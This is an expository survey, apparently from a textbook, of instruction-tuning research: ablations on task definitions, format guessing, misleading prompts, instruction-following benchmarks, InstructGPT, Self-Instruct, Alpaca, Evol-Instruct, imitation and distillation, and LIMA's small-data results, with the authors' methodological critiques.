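To see what each part of the schema contributed, Wang and colleagues trained separate models with different parts in the prompt, and tested each model on prompts of the same kind:

| Prompt contains | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Dataset name and task category | 21.2 |
| Definition | 45.0 |
| Two positive examples | 49.3 |
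| Definition and two positive examples | 54.3 |
| The same, plus two negative examples | 54.3 |
| The same, plus negative examples and explanations | 52.6 |
| Definition and four positive examples | 53.5 |

Adding the definition to two examples raised the score by 5 points. Adding negative examples did not help, and adding explanations lowered the score. Models trained on only one kind of instruction also did poorly when given the other. A model trained on instructions containing two examples scored 22.4 when given only a definition, about the same as models trained and tested with only the task's name. A model trained on both definitions and examples scored 42.1 with a definition alone and 49.0 with two examples alone.

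Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, took the definitions themselves apart. They labeled the definitions' content by its function, such as describing the input, listing the possible labels or explaining what a label means. Then they retrained models with one kind of content missing throughout. Two worked examples stayed in every prompt. These are ROUGE-L scores on tasks that they held back for validation:

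| Definition | BART-Large (400 million) | T5-Large (770 million) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Full, with its words shuffled | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Without any label information | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Without the description of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Full | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

Removing the label information eliminated the entire benefit of having a definition. Removing the description of the input lowered T5-XL's score by 2 points but raised T5-Large's. T5-XL scored 53.2 with a form listing only the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels, nearly as well as with full definitions. Yin and colleagues also wrote a program that deleted phrases from a definition as long as the model's score didn't fall. For T5-XL, it removed about 60 percent of the text, often leaving the rest ungrammatical, and the score on fresh examples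 rose from 50.3 to 53.1.

### Guessing in the right format

Kung and Peng ran similar experiments and argued for a harsher conclusion, that much of the gain from instruction tuning may come from learning which outputs are allowed rather than how to follow the instructions. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the same collection, with 10 to 800 examples per task, and altered the instructions in two ways.

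In the first experiment, they replaced each definition with a bare list of labels, or with nothing if the task was to write free text. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given the original definitions. In the second, they kept the definition but trained the model with a misleading example, whose output had the right form but was wrong for its input. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference when they later tested the model with correct examples. With 200, the model trained on correct examples did slightly better.

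They also built a baseline that knows the permitted labels and picks one at random. On the classification tasks, the percentages were:

| Model | Answers that are valid labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before instruction tuning | 27 | 12.8 |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97 | 43 |
| Random choice among the valid labels | 100 | 42.6 |

Tuning on one example per task more than tripled accuracy, but only to the level of guessing. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it shows how misleading it can be to compare with an untuned model. But one example per task is very little training. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52 percent, and LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, reached 59 percent after tuning on the collection. Guessing the format can't account for the last 9 to 17 points of these scores.

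The first experiment doesn't show that the model ignores instructions as a whole, because its prompts still contained two correct worked examples. An example like "eat : fork. cook : ?" with the answer "pan" makes the analogy task clear without a definition. The experiment shows only that a definition adds little for a small model that already has examples. When Kung and Peng gave misleading examples at test time, scores fell for all the models they compared, most of all on analogies.

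Another result from Yin and colleagues is hard to explain by format learning alone. When the test labels had already appeared in training tasks, removing the list of labels made no difference, but removing the explanations of what the labels meant lowered scores by 13 points. The models apparently used these explanations to work out what a familiar label such as "yes" meant in a new task.

### Prompts that ask the wrong question

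Webson and Pavlick had already questioned whether models use the meaning of an instruction in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021). They wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Some described the task properly, some asked for a different task, and some put an irrelevant sentence between the premise and the hypothesis. When models could also learn from labeled examples, irrelevant templates worked as well as proper ones, even for GPT-3 with 16 examples in its prompt.

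A model can learn the task from labeled examples whatever the template's wording, so tests without examples better show whether it reads the instruction. In those tests, T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, scored 78 percent both with a proper question about whether the hypothesis follows and with a question about whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would always have said yes and scored 52.7 percent. T0++ still scored 72 percent when a remark about the inflections of Middle English replaced the question.

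Evidently T0++ inferred a likely task from the two sentences and the choice between "yes" and "no", and did that task instead of the stated one. The answer words mattered more than the question. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points for ALBERT, a 235-million-parameter model, after training on 32 examples. This fits the later findings about labels.

### Does the criticism apply to current models?

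How much a model uses the instruction depends partly on its size. Yin and colleagues found that a full definition raised BART-Large's score by 1.5 points, T5-Large's by 4 and T5-XL's by 9.4. Webson and Pavlick found the same trend when they gave models no examples. T0 with 3 billion parameters did no better with proper templates than with misleading ones. The 11-billion version did better with proper templates than with extremely misleading ones, and T0++, which is the same size, did significantly better with proper templates than with every other kind.

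The type of training also matters, since a model trained on varied requests seems to need the definitions that a model trained on a fixed set of tasks can learn to do without. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, without training it on their collection. Replacing the definitions with their stripped-down versions lowered its score on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, even with a worked example in the prompt. LLaMA models trained and tested on stripped-down definitions lost only 3 points.

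Larger models still respond to irrelevant text, however. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that raised scores on seven question-answering and reasoning tests despite having no apparent connection to the task. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2 percent with the prompts they found, against 59.8 percent with a standard prompt to reason step by step. The question was always in the input, so the model could still read what to do, and the search kept only the best of many candidates. The result therefore shows that models are sensitive to wording, but not that they ignore the task. A more worrying result is that prompts found this way usually made models give even or prime numbers more reliably than a direct order did.

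In all these accuracy tests, a model can often find the right answer without the instruction. One way around this is to run controlled experiments with artificial rules, and another is to ask for something that no model would do by default. IFEval, released in 2023, contains requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. Frontier models now score close to 100 percent on it. Some of this comes from familiarity with the test's 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit a small set of constraints and generalise poorly to new ones.

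Harder tests suggest that current models usually interpret instructions correctly but can't always carry them out. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three unusual format constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4 percent of conversations. The models met 90.6 percent of requirements about meaning, such as keeping to a persona, though a model judge scored most of those.

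Models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last, so forgetting doesn't explain the failures on format. Letting Qwen3.5-27B reason before answering raised its score from 22.3 to 37.6 percent, which would make sense if the difficulty lies in planning and checking the answer.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on writing documents to a specification. A prompt might ask for one section in German that uses the word "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to a single section. A model that ignored the wording of its instructions could not score nearly that high. When the constraints applied to the whole document, no model scored above 0.85 on either set of tasks, even though there were far fewer of them. The model judge agreed only moderately well with human graders, so small differences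 between models mean little.

The nearest modern equivalent of Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates is *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a test from ByteDance and several Chinese universities. Its instructions go against a chat model's habits, such as by requesting code without comments or a deliberately wrong answer. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 75.7 percent. Qwen3-30B scored 30.4 percent in its ordinary instruction-tuned version and 49.2 percent in the version that reasons first. DeepSeek-V3.1 never gave a wrong answer when asked to. The paper attributes such failures to the conventions of supervised fine-tuning data, in which annotators nearly always write tidy, correct responses. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it compared finished models without varying their training data.

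## InstructGPT and Alpaca: training on requests like those users make, 2022 and 2023

FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct all learned from datasets that researchers had built to train and test language models. Paying customers ask for other things, such as an advertisement or a reply to an awkward email. OpenAI therefore tuned GPT-3 on requests closer to those its customers sent, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training. The first is instruction tuning on responses written by people. In the second, people rank several model outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The third uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. InstructGPT usually refers to the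 model after all three stages, so the model after the first stage is called the supervised model here.

### Who wrote the examples

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote responses to 12,725 training prompts. They also wrote 11,295 of those prompts, and the other 1,430 came from customers. OpenAI needed the contractors' prompts to get started, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

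Some of the contractors' prompts were tasks they made up freely. Others followed uses that people had named when they applied for access to GPT-3. A third kind had an instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI turned each such prompt into several training examples by varying which worked examples it included. The dataset therefore had fewer than 11,295 distinct instructions from contractors.

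The responses were fairly short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Contractors had to work out what the user wanted when the prompt didn't state it directly, and skip prompts that were too unclear. OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness in the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they later rated the finished models.

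Training made 16 passes over this small dataset. The model began to overfit after one pass, as measured by validation loss, but Ouyang and colleagues continued because further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of its responses. Evidently, a model's responses can improve even as it gets worse at predicting the reference responses.

### What customers asked for

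The contractors also sorted customers' prompts by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% |
| Questions with no source text | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Classification and question answering, which are common in research datasets because a program can score them, made up about 18 percent of the prompts. Writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent.

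To test how much it mattered to train on requests like those users make, Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on a sample of the T0++ data. For each dataset, they kept the version of the model that the reward model scored highest, which in both cases had trained on 896,000 examples. Contractors then compared these models' responses to customers' prompts with the supervised model's. The model trained on FLAN's data won 29.8 percent of its comparisons, and the one trained on T0++ data won 26.8 percent. The paper calls them "slightly worse", which seems an understatement. Both models beat untuned GPT-3 when it had no special prompt, but only matched GPT-3 when it was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples.

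The supervised model was trained on about a seventieth as many examples as the FLAN model, so the amount of data can't explain its lead. More training on FLAN's data would probably not have helped, because the FLAN model's score from the reward model stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

The evaluation favored the supervised model in two ways. The test prompts came from the same service as the training prompts, though from different customers, and the raters belonged to the team that had written the training responses. In other comparisons, contractors who had written no training data ranked OpenAI's models in much the same way, so the raters probably weren't just rewarding their own style.

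### Two tests with opposite winners

On the 119 unseen English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, the order was reversed. Tk-Instruct, trained entirely on research tasks, beat the full InstructGPT by 9.9 points at one-sixteenth the size. Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out that some test tasks had been in InstructGPT's training data, but any overlap would have helped InstructGPT.

Part of the lead may come from the scoring. Most of the benchmark's reference answers are short, and ROUGE-L penalises extra words. If the reference is "pan", the correct answer "You would use a pan to cook" scores 25 out of 100. But the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference in 77 percent of cases.

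A simpler explanation is that each model won on the kind of request it had trained on. The two comparisons alone can't establish this, because Tk-Instruct and InstructGPT also had different base models. A better test appeared in December 2022 in *Self-Instruct*. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 itself on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and compared the result with text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning.

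When the prompt contained only a task definition, the model tuned on research tasks scored 49.5 on the benchmark and the InstructGPT model scored 40.8. The InstructGPT model did much better than the other model on 252 new requests about things like email, social media and programming. Both models were tuned from the same base model. Variety among research tasks apparently does not make up for a lack of the open-ended requests that users send.

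### Self-Instruct: a base model writes its own training data

Few research groups could hire 40 contractors or collect customers' prompts. *Self-Instruct* offered a way to get varied requests from a base model. The procedure starts with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one worked example. These seed tasks form the initial pool, and GPT-3 then expands it in repeated rounds:

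1. **Write new instructions.** The program picks eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and shows them to GPT-3 as a list to continue. The model-written ones add variety.
2. **Check for classification.** GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction asks for one of a small set of labels. Its prompt contains 12 instructions that do and 19 that don't.
3. **Write inputs and responses.** For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input, if one is needed, and then a response. For classification tasks, it lists the possible labels first and then writes an input to fit each one.
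4. **Filter.** The program discards instructions that are too similar to one already in the pool, along with other likely failures, and adds the rest to the pool.

The classification check is needed because GPT-3 tends to write inputs that all have the same label. For example, when prompted for sentences to test for grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct ones. A model trained on those examples could learn to answer "no error" every time. Choosing the label first ensures that every label appears.

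The similarity filter uses ROUGE-L, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Two invented pairs show what this does:

| Instruction in the pool | New instruction | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the sentence below into French | Translate the sentence below into Korean | 0.83 | Rejected |
| Write a polite email to my landlord about the broken heating | Draft a letter asking a landlord to repair the heating | 0.38 | Kept |

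The instructions in the first pair require different skills, while those in the second describe nearly the same task. Because the filter compares wording, it only roughly controls the number of different tasks. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, examples with the same input but different outputs, and responses that only repeat the input.

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. Responses averaged 19 words. One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 200 examples:

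| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the response correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at generating tasks than at completing them, and nearly half the examples had some fault. Tuning GPT-3 on them still raised its score on Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9, just below the InstructGPT model's 40.8. On the 252 user-style requests, the tuned model beat GPT-3 tuned on T0's data or on Super-NaturalInstructions by a wide margin, and its share of acceptable responses was within 5 percentage points of the InstructGPT model's. The people who had written the requests rated the responses, so they knew what a good answer looked like but also had a stake in the outcome.

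Most of the 33-point gain probably came from GPT-3 learning to attempt the task and end its response, rather than from new ability. Before tuning, it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop. But it had scored 45.0 on the same tasks when the prompt included two worked examples, so it could already do much of what was asked. Tuning also had no outside source of knowledge, because GPT-3 had generated the training data itself. This account would also explain why so many wrong answers in the training data did so little harm, since an incorrect response can still have the right form.

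Wang and colleagues also tested how the quantity and quality of the training data affected performance. Performance on the user-style requests improved up to about 16,000 instructions and then nearly levelled off, while performance on the benchmark levelled off after a few hundred. When they kept the same instructions but had a stronger InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, rewrite all the responses, the result on user-style requests improved by 10 percent. Past 16,000 instructions, better responses evidently helped more than additional instructions.

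### Alpaca: the same method with a stronger teacher

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford made that substitution from the start. They used the same 175 seed tasks and had text-davinci-003 write both the new instructions and the responses. They simplified the procedure and got 52,000 examples for less than $500. Tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

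This changed the method, because GPT-3 had learned from its own text, while LLaMA was learning from a model that OpenAI had already tuned on human-written responses. Training one model on another's outputs is a form of distillation, and the model that produces the outputs is called the teacher. Alpaca therefore benefited indirectly from some of the work of OpenAI's contractors, which the $600 doesn't include.

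Five student authors compared Alpaca's responses with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, on the *Self-Instruct* user-style requests, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised that such a small model did so well, but acknowledged that their test might be limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city was the capital only until 1974. Alpaca's answers, like its teacher's, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's.

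Alpaca made research on instruction tuning affordable for university groups. They could change the data, retrain the model and compare the results. LIMA soon compared Alpaca with a model tuned on 1,000 chosen examples. But companies could not use Alpaca, because LLaMA's license ruled out commercial use and OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' outputs to build competing models.

### Making the instructions harder

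Most of Alpaca's instructions were easy. *Evol-Instruct*, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), has a language model rewrite them to be more difficult. It starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and applies one of six operations to each, chosen at random. Here is what each might do to the invented instruction "Plan a day trip to Vienna":

| Operation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Plan a day trip to Vienna for under 60 euros. |
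| Deepen the question | Plan a day trip to Vienna and explain what each stop shows about the city's history. |
| Make it more specific | Plan a day of visits to Vienna's museums of modern art. |
| Require more reasoning | Plan a day trip to Vienna, comparing routes to find the order of stops with the least walking. |
| Complicate the input | Plan a day trip to Vienna using this table of opening hours. (The table follows.) |
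| Write a new, rarer instruction | Plan a day of birdwatching on the Danube islands. |

The first five prompts make an instruction harder, and the sixth broadens the range of topics. The rewriting prompts ask for an instruction only "a bit harder" and allow 10 to 20 extra words, because a model trained on a dataset full of extremely difficult instructions might generalise badly. ChatGPT rewrote the instructions and then wrote the responses.

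The program rejects a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, or if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt. It also rejects an instruction if the response contains only punctuation and very common words, or if the response includes "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words. After a rejection, the original instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt. Four rounds took about 624,000 requests to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 instructions.

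The WizardLM team tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 of these and compared it with Vicuna, a LLaMA model tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Ten annotators ranked the answers. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test of 218 instructions, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test, which had mostly easier questions.

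Human annotators preferred WizardLM to ChatGPT in 28.0 percent of comparisons and ChatGPT in 40.8 percent. On the hardest instructions, they preferred WizardLM in 42.9 percent and ChatGPT in 35.0 percent. That result is suspicious because WizardLM is a small model and ChatGPT was its teacher, and when GPT-4 graded the same answers, it rated ChatGPT higher. The paper attributes the disagreement partly to the annotators' preference for tidy formatting. GPT-4 also rated WizardLM clearly below ChatGPT at code, mathematics and reasoning.

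Evol-Instruct makes instructions harder, longer and more varied together, so the comparison with Vicuna can't show which change helped. In *Tree-Instruct*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these effects. They represented each instruction as a tree of connected ideas and had GPT-4 add a set number of nodes, each a noun or verb, which kept the instruction closer to its original topic. Starting with 1,000 Alpaca instructions and using GPT-4's responses, they found that adding 3, 6 and 10 nodes improved performance by 13, 20 and 26 percent.

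The changes also lengthened the instructions, from an average of 186 tokens to 607 with ten added nodes. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another model on 4,000 of the original instructions, to match the total number of tokens. Training on the ten-node instructions still gave a gain of more than 15 percent over this model. Extra text explains part of the benefit, but difficulty seems to help as well. In the same experiments, training on the ten-node instructions alone worked better than training on easy, then medium, then hard ones.

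### What imitation passes on

By spring 2023, several groups were reporting that small models tuned on ChatGPT's outputs were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by varying the size of the base model (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion) and the amount of imitation data (up to 150 million tokens).

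Their main dataset came from conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared on the web and from public collections of its answers. It was much more varied than Super-NaturalInstructions, so repetitive instructions would be an unlikely explanation for any failure. On average, a request's closest match in the dataset had a BLEU similarity of 8 percent, compared with 61 percent for a sample of Super-NaturalInstructions of similar size.

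About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They rated around 70 percent of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the ratings soon stopped improving as the amount of imitation data grew, and benchmark scores did not improve. Models trained on the broad data did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on exam questions (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) and programming problems (HumanEval).

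A comparison of the answers' style helps to explain the high ratings:

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit. The models had picked up the confident tone by 20 million tokens and came close to this limit with 150 million. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model each explained a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowdworker who doesn't know the subject could easily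 rate them equal. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, so replacing the crowdworkers with a model judge did not solve the problem.

Gudibande and colleagues also built a narrow dataset for one skill. They asked ChatGPT for 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. The percentages of correct answers on that benchmark were:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
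| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, and the narrow data closed more than half of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap. The data more likely taught LLaMA to give brief answers from what it already knew than to recall new facts from its teacher. It is hard to believe that 6,000 questions taught it enough facts to explain the gain, just as a few dozen examples can't have taught GPT-3 the answers to WebQuestions.

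The scoring makes this more likely because it counts an answer only if it exactly matches the reference, so a chatty reply can be marked wrong even when it contains the right name. The drop from 17 to 10 may therefore partly reflect a change of style rather than a loss of knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues also suggest that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks' format. However, the flat results on exam questions and programming still count against the broader claim that imitation had made these models nearly equal to ChatGPT.

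They conclude that the base model's ability matters most. Using a larger base model steadily raised benchmark scores, while adding imitation data did not. They also warn that training a weak model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. The tuned models still followed instructions far better than their base models and produced less toxic text, having learned from ChatGPT's responses to decline some requests. With a strong enough base model, imitation could save the cost of human-written responses.

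### Better responses and distilled reasoning

In their critique, Gudibande and colleagues tested one simple kind of imitation, in which a model of at most 13 billion parameters learned from whatever answers ChatGPT users had posted. They say that better ways of collecting data might change the result, and later researchers tried several.

Microsoft's Orca, from June 2023, was trained on explanations. Microsoft prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer millions of questions, many from Longpre and colleagues' Flan Collection, and to justify their answers step by step. Orca had 13 billion parameters, the same as the largest model in the critique. On BIG-Bench Hard, it scored more than twice as high as a Vicuna model of that size and roughly matched ChatGPT. The benchmark counts only correct answers, so a confident style could not have produced this gain.

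In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) built training data without a stronger model. They trained a model to write instructions that passages of human-written web text could answer. The model then selected the best pairs of instructions and passages for its own training. After two rounds, LLaMA tuned on this data outperformed every other LLaMA-based model on the AlpacaEval leaderboard that had been trained without a stronger model's outputs. The comparison excludes models trained on such outputs, so it doesn't show that human-written text is better than a stronger model's outputs.

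The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the clearest counterexample in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, to help produce about 800,000 training examples. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, smaller models improved far more than a change in style could explain. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent.

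These results show that imitation can transfer more than style, but they fit much of the original analysis. The critique had found that imitation works for skills that the data covers heavily, and most of DeepSeek's examples were about reasoning. Even at 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would total 800 million tokens, more than five times the critique's largest dataset. The Qwen models also had much stronger pretraining in mathematics than LLaMA had in 2023. And a worked solution, unlike a list of unrelated facts, gives a model a procedure it can reuse on new problems.

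Model-written data is now routine. In their 2025 survey, Han and colleagues name three main sources of instruction data: expert annotation, distillation from larger models, and self-improvement methods such as *Self-Instruct*. Models write most of the data in the last two. NVIDIA reported in 2024 that over 98 percent of the data it used to align its Nemotron-4 340B model was synthetic, and in 2025 Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from larger ones. Companies rarely publish such figures for their strongest models, so there is no reliable overall share for 2025 or 2026. Researchers first extended the practice to images in 2023 with LLaVA, for which GPT-4 wrote conversations about images without access to the images themselves.

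## LIMA: a thousand examples, and what tuning adds

*Self-Instruct* had found that beyond about 16,000 instructions, better responses helped more than extra instructions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this idea much further in *LIMA*, tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. Later experiments support part of this claim and count against another part, and some of the dispute comes from the claim's loose wording.

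### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that were as varied as possible and responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They used these sources:

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
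| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

Zhou and colleagues sampled from 174 sites in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers, and spread the sample so that the largest sites would not dominate. They took highly rated questions and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. A program then removed answers with fewer than 1,200 or more than 4,096 characters, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. For wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, the title became the prompt and the article became the response. The most popular Reddit answers are often jokes, so the researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand.

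The LIMA team began most of the answers it wrote by acknowledging the question, because early experiments suggested that this format helped. Thirteen of the team's prompts are requests for something harmful, and in its answers the team refused at least part of each request and explained why.

The wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but about half of the response tokens. Every response token usually counts equally in the loss, so the articles probably had more than a fifth of the influence on the model.

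Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for up to 15 passes over the data and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its answers to 50 development prompts. They could not rely on the loss on held-out text because it rose while the answers improved, as Ouyang and colleagues had also found with InstructGPT.

### The human study

For the main test, the researchers used 230 prompts from a second group of authors and 70 from Reddit. Each model answered each prompt once. Crowdworkers then saw two answers side by side and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better.

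| LIMA compared with | LIMA's answer equal or preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues also tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples, and crowdworkers preferred LIMA to this model overall. Both models started from LLaMA 65B, so the tuning data must explain most of the difference. But LIMA's training responses were mostly written by people and often very long, so the comparison doesn't show that a small dataset is an advantage in itself.

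The percentages in the table count ties as well as wins, so LIMA's 43 percent against GPT-4 doesn't show how often its answer was preferred outright. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent of comparisons.

The judgments were fairly consistent. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, crowdworkers agreed with one another 82 percent of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. But they could agree on a wrong answer, because they were asked which answer would satisfy them better if they needed the help and were not required to check facts.

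The test prompts also resembled the training prompts. Of the 50 test prompts that Zhou and colleagues examined, 43 had a training example of a related kind, such as advice or a letter. They rated 25 of LIMA's 50 answers excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 as failures. On 20 prompts with no related training example, LIMA failed 4 times. This suggests that it generalised reasonably well, although the sample is small.

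A later experiment shows how far preference and accuracy can diverge. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's data and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K (grade-school math problems) or SubQA (questions that require combining two facts). OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the answers, using the wording from LIMA's study.

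| Test | Correct, LIMA data | Correct, task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On the math problems, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong, but on SubQA it favored the more accurate model. A preference rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the preferred model is more accurate. It is more informative for requests with no single correct answer, such as those for parenting advice or a comedy sketch in LIMA's test set.

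### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used at least 2,000 examples per run, because training was less stable with 1,000. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five responses to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of response quality, LIMA compared tuning on 2,000 filtered examples from Stack Exchange with tuning on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the average grade by half a point. The filters removed short answers and answers in the wrong tone as well as poorly rated ones, so the experiment changed length and style along with quality.

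The grading instructions reserve the top grade for answers organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so a model could gain part of that half point by learning to lay out its answers better, without getting more of them right.

To test the effect of diversity, Zhou and colleagues compared filtered Stack Exchange data, which has many kinds of questions, with wikiHow data, in which every prompt is a "how to" question. The model trained on Stack Exchange did significantly better. They warn that the two sources may differ in other ways that matter. Length is an obvious one, since the average wikiHow response in their main dataset is more than three times as long as the average Stack Exchange response. The result is therefore only weak evidence that diversity helps.

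LIMA tests the effect of quantity by repeatedly doubling the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data. ChatGPT's helpfulness grades stayed roughly flat over a 16-fold increase. The paper concludes that adding examples does little unless the prompts also become more diverse. That may be right, but every added example came from the same source, and the grades may not reflect small gains in accuracy. The plateau is therefore better evidence against collecting more of the same kind of data than against large datasets in general.

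### Thirty conversations

Each of LIMA's 1,000 examples has one prompt and one response. Zhou and colleagues held ten conversations with the model, and it often referred correctly to earlier messages, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. They then added 30 conversations to the data, writing 10 themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and tuned the base model again. In ten new conversations based on the same prompts, the model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent.

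The test used only ten conversations, but the drop in failures is large. Thirty dialogues contain far too little text to teach a model how conversation works, so the base model must already have learned most of it. Adding six training examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with given headings, had a similar effect. LIMA could then write a marketing plan with five requested sections, although none of its training examples was a marketing plan.

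### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues generalised from these results to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their term for the later tuning) teaches the model which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If this is correct, they argue, a small set of examples should be enough for this tuning.

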